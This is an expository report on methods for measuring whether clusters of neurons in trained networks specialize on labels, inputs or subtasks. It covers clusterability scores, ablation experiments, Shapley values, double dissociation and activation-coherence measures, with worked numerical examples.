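# Measuring whether a cluster of neurons specializes on particular labels, inputs or subtasks

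## Clusters of neurons and what specialization would mean

Specialization is the degree to which one part of a trained artificial neural network serves a particular label, kind of input or subtask more than it serves others. The part is usually a cluster, a set of neurons that researchers have grouped by some rule before knowing anything about what those neurons do. The question matters most in interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because people could study a network of specialized clusters one cluster at a time. Neuroscientists have long asked the same question about regions of the brain, and several of the measures come from neuroscience. Much of the literature uses the word "modularity", for which Sun and Guyon found no universally accepted definition in *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023).

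### Units, layers and weights

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to other units.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. If a layer of n units feeds another layer of n units, the n × n weights between them form a weight matrix, where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. Many image networks also have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of activations called a channel, and studies of clusters count each channel as one unit. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs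 are. Ordinary training does not explicitly require units to form groups.

### Three ways to form clusters

Neurons can be grouped using the network's weights alone. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each unit is a node and each weight is an edge, weighted by its absolute value. A good division keeps the heavy edges inside groups. The paper scores a division by its normalized cut, where lower is better. Each group contributes the total weight of the edges leaving it, divided by the summed connection weight of all its members, and the normalized cut is the sum of these fractions. With 12 groups, a random division would score about 11. The paper's small fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and most scored lower after it.

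Finding the division with the lowest possible cut takes too long in a large graph, so they used spectral clustering to approximate it. The algorithm gives each unit a short list of coordinates, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Strongly connected units end up close together in these coordinates, and a standard routine then groups the points into k clusters. The procedure doesn't use images or activations at any stage.

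Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same spectral algorithm but linked units by their activity. They ran the network on a set of images, recorded every unit, and linked each pair by their squared Spearman correlation, which measures how well the rank order of one unit's activity across the images matches the other's. Because the correlation is squared, two units that always move in opposite directions count as closely linked. Correlation can also link units in any two layers, while weights only link neighboring layers. Hod and colleagues then split their clusters by layer and analyzed each piece separately, since layers at different depths tend to hold different kinds of information.

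Researchers can also assign the clusters first and train afterward. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) cut layers into four equal blocks of adjacent units and added a clusterability loss, a term in the training objective that rewards connection weight inside the blocks. They had also tried starting from clusters found by a spectral method, but the small advantage disappeared during training. The choice of blocks is arbitrary, which is reasonable because the units of an untrained layer are interchangeable.

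Filan and colleagues tried a milder version. They gave each hidden unit one of c random tags, multiplied every weight between different tags by a number β below 1 and every weight within a tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), then trained the network as usual. With four tags and β = 0.5, weights between tags shrink by half and weights within a tag grow 2.5 times, which leaves the average size of the weights unchanged. Rossigneux and Haroun also start from equal blocks in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), and they point out that such a partition fixes where the modules are without assigning them roles.

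### Clusterability and the modularity score

Golechha and colleagues measure how well a grouping fits a weight matrix by its clusterability, C:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) ÷ (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

In this example, two layers have four units each. In both layers, units 1 and 2 belong to cluster A, and units 3 and 4 belong to cluster B. Rows are the sending units, and columns are the receiving units.

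| | A1 | A2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **A2** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **B3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **B4** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The squares of all sixteen entries add up to 40. The squares in the top-left and bottom-right blocks, where sender and receiver share a cluster, add up to 36, so C = 36/40 = 0.9. If the same units are grouped as {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead, the within-cluster squares add up to 18, so C falls to 0.45.

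That second value is close to chance. With k equal clusters, the within-cluster blocks cover 1/k of the matrix, so weights spread without regard to the clusters give a C of roughly 1/k. A C of 0.5 is therefore about chance for two clusters but high for eight. Ordinary networks score close to chance. Golechha and colleagues got 0.6 when they spectrally divided an image classifier into two clusters, where chance is 0.5, and 0.24 for four clusters in Pythia-70m, a small language model, where chance is 0.25.

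The older measure is the modularity score, Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, devised for networks of any kind, such as friendships in a karate club. They saw that the share of connections inside groups is a poor guide by itself, because putting everything into a single group makes that share perfect. So they subtracted what chance would give:

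Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all connections that run inside group i, and aᵢ is the share of all connection ends that attach to members of group i. If connections were placed without regard to the groups, the share inside group i would be aᵢ², and Q would be zero. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes Q as the number of connections within groups minus the number expected if connections were placed at random.

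In the matrix above, 12 of the 16 possible connections exist and 8 of them lie inside a cluster. Each cluster has half of the connection ends, so Q = 8/12 − (0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.17. The same matrix has a clusterability of 0.9. Q is lower partly because of the subtraction and partly because its original form treats a connection as present or absent, so the weight of 3 counts the same as the weight of 1. Without pruning, every weight in a layer is usually nonzero, and Q for two equal clusters is then exactly zero however unequal the weights are. Golechha and colleagues gave this as their reason for a new measure. They wanted to penalize large weights between clusters more than small ones. Squaring the weights does this and also stops positive and negative weights from canceling.

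The maximum of C is 1 for any number of clusters, while the maximum of Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, or 0.5 for two groups. Q can also be computed on a table of similarities between units instead of their connections, as in *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022). A high score then means that the units fall into groups that behave alike, and implies nothing about their wiring. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from Filan's group, uses the normalized cut rather than Q, despite the word "modular" in its title. It describes its trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than untrained networks or ones with shuffled weights.

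### Structure and function

Clusterability, the normalized cut, and Q on a weight matrix describe structure, meaning how neurons are connected, whereas specialization concerns what they do. In neuroscience, according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a system shows functional specialization if a particular function consistently recruits only part of it. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) gives a fuller list of properties, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A functional module carries out only part of the overall function, responds only to certain inputs, can fail without disturbing other modules, and has limited access to information outside itself.

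A cluster of units with few outside connections does not necessarily have a function of its own. Béna and Goodman tested whether such clusters specialize in about the most favorable setting possible. They built networks from two densely connected modules with sparse links between them, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognize, and varied the number of links. Even when the modularity Q was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5, the modules specialized only weakly. A few links can carry a lot of information, and each module contained a good deal of information about the other's digit.

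A network can also keep its functions separate without having separate clusters of units. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two units' activations and another depends on their difference. Deleting either unit damages both tasks, but removing only the sum damages only the first task. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports this kind of separation in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. The test was double dissociation, in which removing one part harms task A and spares task B, while removing another part does the reverse. For one pair of tasks, in networks whose units use the smooth function tanh, the best-known way of sorting units into two sets gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the activations before dividing them raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to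 0.47. Failing to find specialized clusters of units is therefore weak evidence that a network mixes its functions together.

### Labels, input features and subtasks

A cluster can specialize on an output label, meaning the network needs it more for one answer, such as "truck", than for others. It can specialize on an input feature, such as a color or the left half of the picture, and respond to that feature whatever the right answer is. Or it can specialize on a subtask, which is one part of the computation that leads from input to answer.

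The categories overlap, mostly because "subtask" can mean so many things. Sun and Guyon distinguish parallel subtasks, which can run side by side, from sequential ones, which need an earlier step's result. They count splitting a many-way classification into several smaller ones as a parallel decomposition, and on that view recognizing trucks is a subtask too. Sequential subtasks are easier to distinguish from labels. To read a sign in a photograph, a system first finds the text and then reads it, and a cluster that finds text is equally useful for every word.

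*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses a task that separates specialization on subtasks from specialization on labels or inputs. The networks had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations and an extra input to name the operation. A cluster that the network needs only for multiplying would specialize on a subtask but not on a label, since either operation can produce any answer from 0 to 99. It also wouldn't specialize on any feature of the numbers, because addition receives the same numbers. Someone who tested the cluster only for specialization on answers or digits could easily conclude that it isn't specialized.

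### The idealized specialized network

As a point of comparison for real clusters, Hod and colleagues describe an idealized network in which each subtask is necessary for good performance on the whole task, only one cluster carries out each subtask, and each cluster carries out only one subtask. No one can observe these conditions directly in a trained network without already knowing the subtasks, so they looked for outward signs that would follow if the conditions held.

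Hod and colleagues trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side, where the correct label is the last digit of their sum. When they clustered the units of the first layer, almost all of the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image. In an imagined perfect version of such a network, one cluster reads the left digit, one reads the right digit and one adds them. Ablating the cluster that reads the left digit, which means setting its activity to zero, would leave the rest of the network without information about that digit, and accuracy would fall from 100 percent to about 10. Hod and colleagues call a cluster important when its removal lowers overall accuracy in this way.

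Ablating the left reader lowers accuracy only if the label depends on the left digit and no other cluster can supply the same information. If the label were the right digit, ablating the left reader would not lower accuracy, even though that cluster still did exactly one job. If the network contained two left readers, ablating one would not lower accuracy either, because the other could replace it. Such redundancy means that a small drop in accuracy does not show that a cluster is unused.

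A cluster's importance does not show whether it meets the remaining condition, that each cluster does only one thing. If we merge the left and right readers into one cluster and ablate it, accuracy still falls to about 10 percent. But some units in the merged cluster respond to the left half and others to the right, so they no longer share a feature. Hod and colleagues call a cluster coherent when its units respond to the same features, and they treat coherence as the sign that a cluster does only one thing. This sign is imperfect because a network could use one feature for two purposes.

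In this example, a left digit of 3 can occur with any of the ten labels, and it occurs with each equally often if all digits are equally common. Ablating the left reader therefore hurts performance equally on all labels. A measure of whether a cluster matters more to some labels than to others would give the left reader a score of zero, even though it satisfies every condition of the ideal.

### Three controls

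If ablating a cluster lowers accuracy by 20 points, the cluster may do something essential, or it may simply contain a quarter of its layer. For every cluster they tested, Hod and colleagues therefore drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and ranked the cluster among them. This rules out size and depth as explanations, so any remaining difference must come from which units the clustering rule grouped together. The comparison doesn't show whether training contributed to that difference.

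Researchers also apply the measure to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, to rule out the possibility that it would give the same reading on any such network. This check matters when the measure itself involves training. In an earlier version of *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) considered testing what a module has learned by retraining only its output connections to name a digit. This worked very well even when the module's internal weights were random, because enough of the image survives a pass through random weights for the new connections to identify the digit. A high score would therefore not have shown what the module had learned. They instead passed the module's output through a bottleneck of five units, which is too narrow to carry much of the image. Methods that search for a useful subset of the weights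 run the same risk, because random networks also contain such subsets.

Other studies have used similar controls. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, and then clustered the shuffled network. They repeated this 50 times for most networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared six large language models with GPT-2, a much older trained model that could not do the study's reasoning tasks. In the six models, tasks from the same domain, such as physical or social reasoning, shared 12.9 percent of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which alone could have produced this pattern. But GPT-2 showed only a division between language and everything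 else, which makes the vocabulary explanation much less likely.

When researchers train a network with a penalty meant to create modules, they also need to train one without it, on the same data and with the same architecture, to check whether ordinary training produces as much specialization. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), two fixed groups of units trained to share little information scored 0.173 on an index of how far the groups feed different outputs, compared with 0.021 in networks trained without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the clusterability loss and found that the ordinary image classifier also had label-specific clusters.

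An ordinary network has no assigned clusters, so researchers usually divide it into the same blocks as the clustered network. These blocks are effectively random groups of units, but they can still differ from one another in what they do. The comparison is clearest when both networks perform equally well. If a penalty lowers accuracy, as the clusterability loss did in Golechha and colleagues' test on chemistry questions, a difference between the two networks' clusters may reflect the lower accuracy rather than the clustering.

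## Ablating a cluster and measuring the damage to each class

The most direct way to find out what a cluster contributes is to remove it and see which answers get worse. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain injuries since the nineteenth century, but they cannot choose the injuries. In an artificial network, researchers can delete any cluster, restoring each before deleting the next, and test every damaged version on the same images.

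### The table of clusters by classes

The procedure needs a trained classifier, a division of one of its layers into clusters, and a set of labeled test images. Researchers run the intact network on the images and record its accuracy on each class. Then they ablate one cluster, run the same images again and record the new accuracies. They don't retrain the network after the ablation, since the remaining units could then learn to compensate for the missing cluster. Repeating this for every cluster gives a table with one row per cluster and one column per class.

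This invented example has three clusters and four classes, with equally many test images in each class. The entries are percentages of correct answers.

| | Truck | Ship | Cat | Frog | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intact network** | 96 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 92 |
| **Without A** | 30 | 92 | 84 | 90 | 74 |
| **Without B** | 76 | 74 | 66 | 72 | 72 |
| **Without C** | 95 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 92 |

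Hod and colleagues reduce each row to two numbers. If Δ(c, i) is the drop in accuracy on class i when cluster c is missing, then

importance of c = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy without c, over all images

class-wise range of c = largest Δ(c, i) − smallest Δ(c, i), over all classes i

Removing A lowers accuracy by 66 points on trucks and by 2 points on every other class, so A has an importance of 18 and a range of 64. Removing B lowers accuracy by 20 points on every class, so B has an importance of 20 and a range of 0. C has an importance of 0. Removing it lowers accuracy by at most 1 point on any class and raises accuracy on cats by 2 points, so its range is 1 − (−2) = 3. Removing a cluster can raise accuracy because a cluster can push some images toward the wrong label.

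A and B are almost equally important, and only the range separates them. But the range doesn't show how many classes are damaged. If ablating a cluster did 66 points of damage to three of the classes and 2 points to the fourth, its range would also be 64, but it wouldn't be a truck cluster. The full row is therefore worth keeping.

Chance alone can also produce a range of accuracy drops across classes. Suppose a network correctly classifies every image in a test set with ten classes of 100 images, and ablating a cluster gives each image the same 10 percent chance of being misclassified. The drop in each class's accuracy will then average 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between the largest and smallest of the ten drops will average about 9 points, even though the cluster matters equally to every class.

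If researchers group units by their responses to certain images and then measure the damage on the same images, the clusters may reflect chance features of that set. Hod and colleagues avoided this by measuring the damage on test images they had not used to form the clusters. They ablated each cluster by zeroing all the weights into and out of its units, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as zeroing the units' activity.

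### Necessity and sufficiency

In this report, an OFF-intervention removes one cluster and keeps the rest, to test whether that cluster is necessary. Golechha and colleagues pair it with an ON-intervention, which zeroes every cluster in the layer except one, to test whether the remaining cluster is sufficient. A cluster is necessary only as long as nothing else in the network can replace it, and a "sufficient" cluster still relies on all the other layers.

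ON-interventions on the same invented network might give these accuracies:

| | Truck | Ship | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only A** | 92 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Only B** | 30 | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| **Only C** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Cluster A now looks sufficient for trucks, and the network had already done badly on trucks when the OFF-intervention removed A. B helps with every class but isn't sufficient for any of them. Surprisingly, C now scores 100 percent on cats, although removing it made no difference.

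With only C present, the network labels every image a cat, so it gets a perfect score on cats without distinguishing them from other classes. Each unit adds a constant, called its bias, to its weighted sum. If nothing informative reaches the later layers, the biases determine the output, which is then the same for every image.

The same doubt applies to A's 92 percent on trucks. If the network labels only 5 percent of the other images as trucks, A carries enough information to tell trucks apart, but if it labels 90 percent of them as trucks, A carries almost none. Per-class accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it counts only the images that belong to the class. The results of an ON-intervention should therefore include a count of false alarms, which would also be a useful addition to Golechha and colleagues' finding that one cluster in their image classifier was both necessary and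 sufficient for trucks.

### Redundant clusters and Shapley values

OFF- and ON-interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same cluster. In the next example, two networks each have two clusters that matter for some class, and both networks reach 0.9 accuracy on that class. Either cluster alone is enough to recognize the class in the redundant network, while both are necessary in the cooperative network.

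| Clusters present | Redundant network | Cooperative network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An OFF-intervention on A does not reduce performance in the redundant network but reduces it by 0.8 in the cooperative one, so A looks useless in the first and essential in the second. An ON-intervention on A gives a performance of 0.9 in the redundant network and 0.1 in the cooperative one, so A now looks fully capable in the first and useless in the second. All four measurements are correct, but someone who ran only one kind of intervention would draw the wrong conclusion about one of the networks.

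The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. It can also give each cluster a single number for its contribution to accuracy. To calculate it, we start with no clusters present, add them one at a time and record how much each one raises the accuracy. We then average each cluster's contribution over all possible orders.

In the redundant network, if A joins first, it raises accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 and contributes 0.8. If A joins second, B has already raised accuracy to 0.9, so A contributes 0. A's average contribution is 0.4. In the cooperative network, A contributes 0 when it joins first and 0.8 when it joins second, which also averages 0.4. B's values are the same by symmetry. The Shapley values are therefore identical in both networks and don't distinguish redundancy from cooperation.

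This happens because Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and two interchangeable clusters must split it equally. Shapley values measure how much credit each cluster deserves. To measure how the clusters interact, researchers can ablate both together and subtract the two separate drops from the joint drop. The result is positive when the clusters can replace each other, as in the redundant network (0.8 − 0 − 0 = 0.8), and negative when they depend on each other, as in the cooperative network (0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8).

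Shapley values do have an advantage when there are more than two clusters. Suppose a class needs any two of four clusters. Removing one leaves three, so every OFF-intervention shows no damage. Keeping only one is not enough, so every ON-intervention gives an accuracy of 0.1. By both tests, none of the four clusters seems to matter, but each has a Shapley value of 0.2. The drawback is that exact values require measuring the accuracy of every combination of clusters, which means 16 combinations for four clusters and 65,536 for sixteen. With many clusters, researchers have to estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

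Redundancy of this kind is common in brains. Damage to one side often has little or no effect on behavior, but damage to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total amount of damage is the same. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, found the same difference in a recurrent network and in simple feedforward ones. An experimenter who damaged only one side at a time could easily miss what either side does. Béna and Goodman, citing work in neuroscience, also warn that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient or even misleading as evidence of cause.

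### Deleting clusters in networks that do modular addition

In some small networks, researchers know enough about what the clusters compute to interpret a missing effect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that add two numbers and wrap around at a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 91, the numbers run from 0 to 90, and 60 + 50 gives 19.

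Most neurons in these networks learn a weighted sum that rises and falls in waves as one of the two inputs runs from 0 to 90. The number of waves, always a whole number, is the neuron's frequency. Neurons with the same frequency form a cluster, and each cluster narrows down the answer. A cluster with frequency 35, for example, can sort the 91 possible answers into 13 sets of 7 and favor the set that contains the right one. Clusters with other frequencies favor other sets, and the network adds up their contributions to pick out a single number.

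About a quarter of the trained networks also contained what McCracken and colleagues call fine-tuning neurons, which respond to a mixture of related frequencies, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. One network had two clusters of four fine-tuning neurons each, and its other clusters consisted of single-frequency neurons. The researchers removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons from one cluster at a time and recorded the loss and accuracy. Deleting all four neurons of either fine-tuning cluster barely changed the accuracy.

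By most standards these clusters are coherent, since their neurons respond to the same family of frequencies. Yet they would seem almost unimportant if judged by an OFF-intervention, possibly because they are small. McCracken and colleagues did not compare them with random groups of four neurons, and they reported the ablations for only one network, so the result can't show that these clusters matter less than expected for their size.

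The fine-tuning clusters may also do useful work that accuracy doesn't measure. The network's answer is the number with the highest output, so accuracy stays the same until a wrong number overtakes the right one. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for idealized neurons, more frequencies tend to widen the gap between the right output and the others. A network can solve the task with a single frequency, though the gap is then small. Removing a cluster may therefore narrow the gap without changing any answers. The loss does change with the gap, so it is worth recording along with accuracy.

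McCracken and colleagues also tested a milder form of damage, multiplying every weight attached to a cluster's neurons by a random factor. The loss stayed stable even when the factors typically ranged from about 0.8 to 1.25. Full deletion is a much harsher test, so a cluster can tolerate random scaling but not deletion.

We would learn little about any of these clusters from their class-wise range, as with the left-digit reader in the two-digit example. When McCracken and colleagues increased both inputs by 2, each cluster's pattern of preferences shifted by about 4, as the right answer does. Removing such a cluster should therefore hurt all 91 answers about equally.

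### What to put in place of the missing activity

Removing a cluster means replacing its activity with something else. Researchers can set the activity to zero, use each unit's average activity over many images, or copy the cluster's activity from another image. The choice can change which clusters look important.

Suppose a later unit receives activity x from one cluster and y from another, and has a bias of −10. Its output is x + y − 10, or zero if that is negative. The value of x varies between 9 and 11 across images, regardless of whether they show trucks. The value of y is 5 on trucks and 0 on everything else. One image in ten is a truck, and the network classifies an image as a truck whenever the later unit's output is above 2. The intact network classifies every truck correctly, because the output is between 4 and 6 on trucks and at most 1 on other images. The table shows the network's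 accuracy on trucks after each kind of replacement.

| Replaced activity | With zero | With the average | With another image's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x (unrelated to trucks)** | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **y (detects trucks)** | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Zeroing x destroys the network's ability to recognize trucks, although x carries no information about them. The later unit's bias of −10 cancels the usual value of x. Without x, the unit's sum is −5 on trucks and −10 on other images, far below anything that occurred in training, so its output is always zero. The main objection to zeroing is that later layers learned to handle a certain range of inputs, and zeroing a cluster that is never near zero in normal operation can do a lot of damage. That damage can then be mistaken for evidence of a function the cluster doesn't have.

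Replacing x with its average value of 10 avoids the problem. But the average of y is 0.5, a value that y never takes. Using it does no harm in this example, but in a real network such an average might push later units into a state that no image would produce.

Copying activity from another image gives each cluster a pattern it could really have had, though the combination of patterns across clusters may still be new. It also changes what the test measures, because the cluster now supplies false information instead of none, and accuracy can fall on classes that didn't depend on it. When y comes from a random image, the network answers "truck" 10 percent of the time regardless of the test image, so it labels 10 percent of trucks correctly and mislabels 10 percent of other images as trucks. The result also depends on which image provides the activity. If the activity for a truck always comes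 from another truck, accuracy on trucks doesn't fall.

The objection to zeroing is especially strong for ON-interventions. Keeping one of four clusters and zeroing the other three removes most of the layer's usual output, so the next layer may fail even if the remaining cluster holds all the information the task requires. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the cluster lacks the information. Networks trained with dropout, which silences random units during training, should be less affected, although losing a whole cluster is different from losing scattered units. Hod and colleagues used dropout when training their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

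Researchers studying language models often select the units that respond most to some kind of text, then compare the effect of ablating them with that of ablating equally many random units. The selected units are often more active than average because of how they were chosen, so zeroing them changes the next layer's input more than zeroing random units does. A larger drop in performance could come from that difference in activity and not from the units' function. Random units with similar activity would make a fairer comparison, and so would replacing activations with their average values instead of zeros.

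### Double dissociation

If ablating a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on cats and 5 points on trucks, the cluster may specialize on cats. Cats may also be harder to classify, in which case any ablation of that size would reduce accuracy more on cats than on trucks.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, showed that damage can be highly selective without specialization. A network with 100 hidden units learned regular items, which followed a shared rule, and irregular items, each with its own arbitrary answer. It saw some items of each kind 20 times as often as others. When Bullinaria removed connections at random, the irregular items failed before the regular ones, although no part of the network specialized on regular items. Rare items also failed before common ones. The items that the network had learned first ended training furthest from the boundary between right and wrong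 answers, so it took more damage to make the network get them wrong.

Early brain researchers had the same difficulty. Davies's *Double Dissociation* recounts Karl Lashley's finding that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than about 15 percent of the cortex, in any location, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half. Someone who tested only a single injury of 30 percent might have concluded that the missing region was devoted to complex mazes.

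In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second injury, in a different place, with the opposite effect. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues used it in their work on recurrent networks. For clusters, it would mean that ablating cluster A hurts performance on trucks but not cats, and ablating cluster B does the opposite. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results, because cats would have to be harder than trucks in one case and easier in the other. The class-wise range of a single cluster can't provide this evidence, because it covers the effects of ablating only that cluster.

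Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation between two tasks as a sign that the mind has separate modules for them. Bullinaria gives the example of two patients with reading disorders. One could read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones, and the other could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

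Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced this pattern in a network without such modules. The network read 40 words by mapping their letters to a meaning and the meaning to a pronunciation. It represented each meaning as a pattern over 98 semantic units, with more units active for concrete words than for abstract ones. A set of clean-up units exchanged signals with the semantic units to correct small errors in the meaning. Both kinds of words used the whole network, but removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mostly impaired reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired reading of concrete words. According to Bullinaria, concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because their patterns were richer, and abstract words relied more on the direct path from letters to meaning.

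Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test in a simpler network with no hidden layer and only two sets of connections, one from letters to meanings and one among the semantic units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the semantic units impaired concrete words more in nearly every case.

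The results for letter-to-meaning connections are striking because damage to this single site sometimes impaired concrete words more and sometimes abstract words more. However, Malharin and colleagues counted a deficit as selective whenever one kind of word did even slightly worse than the other. They also measured errors as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern, which can be larger for words with more features. If damage leaves the output blank, its distance from the target is 4 for a word with 16 active features and 3 for a word with 9. This may account for some of the apparent weakness of concrete words, but it can't explain why abstract words usually did worse after damage to the other site.

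Bullinaria does not regard Plaut's result as a real exception to the usual inference, because the two damaged sites contributed to different degrees to the two kinds of words. On this view, the only disagreement is about whether to call such sites "modules". This reply is convincing for the study of clusters, since specialization is a matter of degree and a site that matters more for concrete words than for abstract ones is specialized to that extent. Plaut's network is a counterexample only to inferring from a double dissociation that each cluster handles one class alone, or that the two clusters work independently.

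Other double dissociations are less informative. Bullinaria found that some appear only because a network is very small. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, so removing it could change answers in almost any direction. This was rare with 100 hidden units. In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria had found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew. Avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

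Differences in the amount of damage can also create a false crossover. In another of Bullinaria's simulations, the network saw each irregular item about 30 times as often as each regular one, which roughly balanced the advantage of being regular. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. Two injuries of different severity could therefore look like a double dissociation in a network without specialized parts. The effect required careful balancing, and Bullinaria got the clearest version only by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections. Still, it is safer to look for double dissociations between clusters whose removal reduces overall accuracy by about the same amount.

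Davies defends the older practice differently, arguing that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation to prove that modules exist. In his view, they infer modules as the best available explanation of a body of evidence, and the network simulations matter because they add rival explanations. Chater is more skeptical, holding that double dissociation is not in general a reliable guide to cognitive structure and that each case needs its own assessment. In practice the two positions are close, since Davies and Chater would both decide each case on its details.

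A double dissociation can also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributed them to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions hurt two classes equally on average, but the difference between the two drops is normally distributed across lesions with a standard deviation of 5 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will hurt the first class by at least 10 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the reverse. Picking one lesion from each of these groups would produce an apparent double dissociation.

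This problem especially affects neuropsychologists because they tend to publish their most unusual cases. It also affects anyone who searches a large table of clusters by classes. With 16 clusters and 10 classes, there are 120 pairs of clusters and 45 pairs of classes, so a double dissociation could appear by accident in 5,400 places. But researchers can lesion a network thousands of times, which they can't do with a patient, and measure how often random groups of neurons of the same size produce an equally strong crossover.

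## Activation coherence and the comparison with random groups

Ablation alone would not reveal that the merged digit reader in the earlier example does two jobs. Coherence measures are meant to detect this. Some show whether a cluster's units respond to the same input features, and others show whether they favor the same label.

### Four measures of coherence

The simplest measure is the mean correlation within a cluster. Researchers record every unit's activity on many images, correlate each pair of units and average the results. The calculation uses no labels, so a high value shows that the units respond to the same inputs, whether or not those inputs form a class. The mean correlation can't serve as an independent test if researchers formed the clusters from the same correlations, because they chose the units for being correlated.

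Class selectivity does use the labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted this index from neuroscience and applied it to single units:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

μ₁ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on trucks and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one.

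Averaging this index over a cluster can be misleading. If one unit responds only to trucks and another only to cats, each has a selectivity of 1, so the average is also 1 even though the pair doesn't specialize in one class. Summing the units' activity before computing the index is safer. With four classes and two equally active units, the truck-and-cat pair would then score 0.5, while a pair of truck units would still score 1.

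Hod and colleagues instead used feature visualization, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make chosen units respond more strongly. After 100 steps, they added up the absolute values of the units' weighted sums before the ReLU function to get the cluster's visualization score. A high score means that one image can strongly affect the whole cluster, which suggests that its units respond to related features.

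For instance, suppose an image has limited contrast, and each of four units reaches 1 if the image matches its preferred pattern perfectly. If all four prefer the same pattern, one image brings them all to 1, for a score of 4. If their patterns have nothing in common, the best image divides its contrast among them, so each unit reaches only 0.5 and the score is 2.

The score ignores signs, so a unit that the image pushes far below zero counts as much as one pushed far above. Two units with exactly opposite preferences therefore look coherent, although ReLU would set one of them to zero.

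The fourth measure is the entropy of the network's output on the optimized image, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to label i. If the network gives one of ten labels a probability of 91 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.5. If it gives every label 10 percent, the entropy is 2.3. Low entropy means that the network assigns most of the probability to one label when shown the image that most affects the cluster, so this measure concerns labels, as does the class-wise range from the ablation tests.

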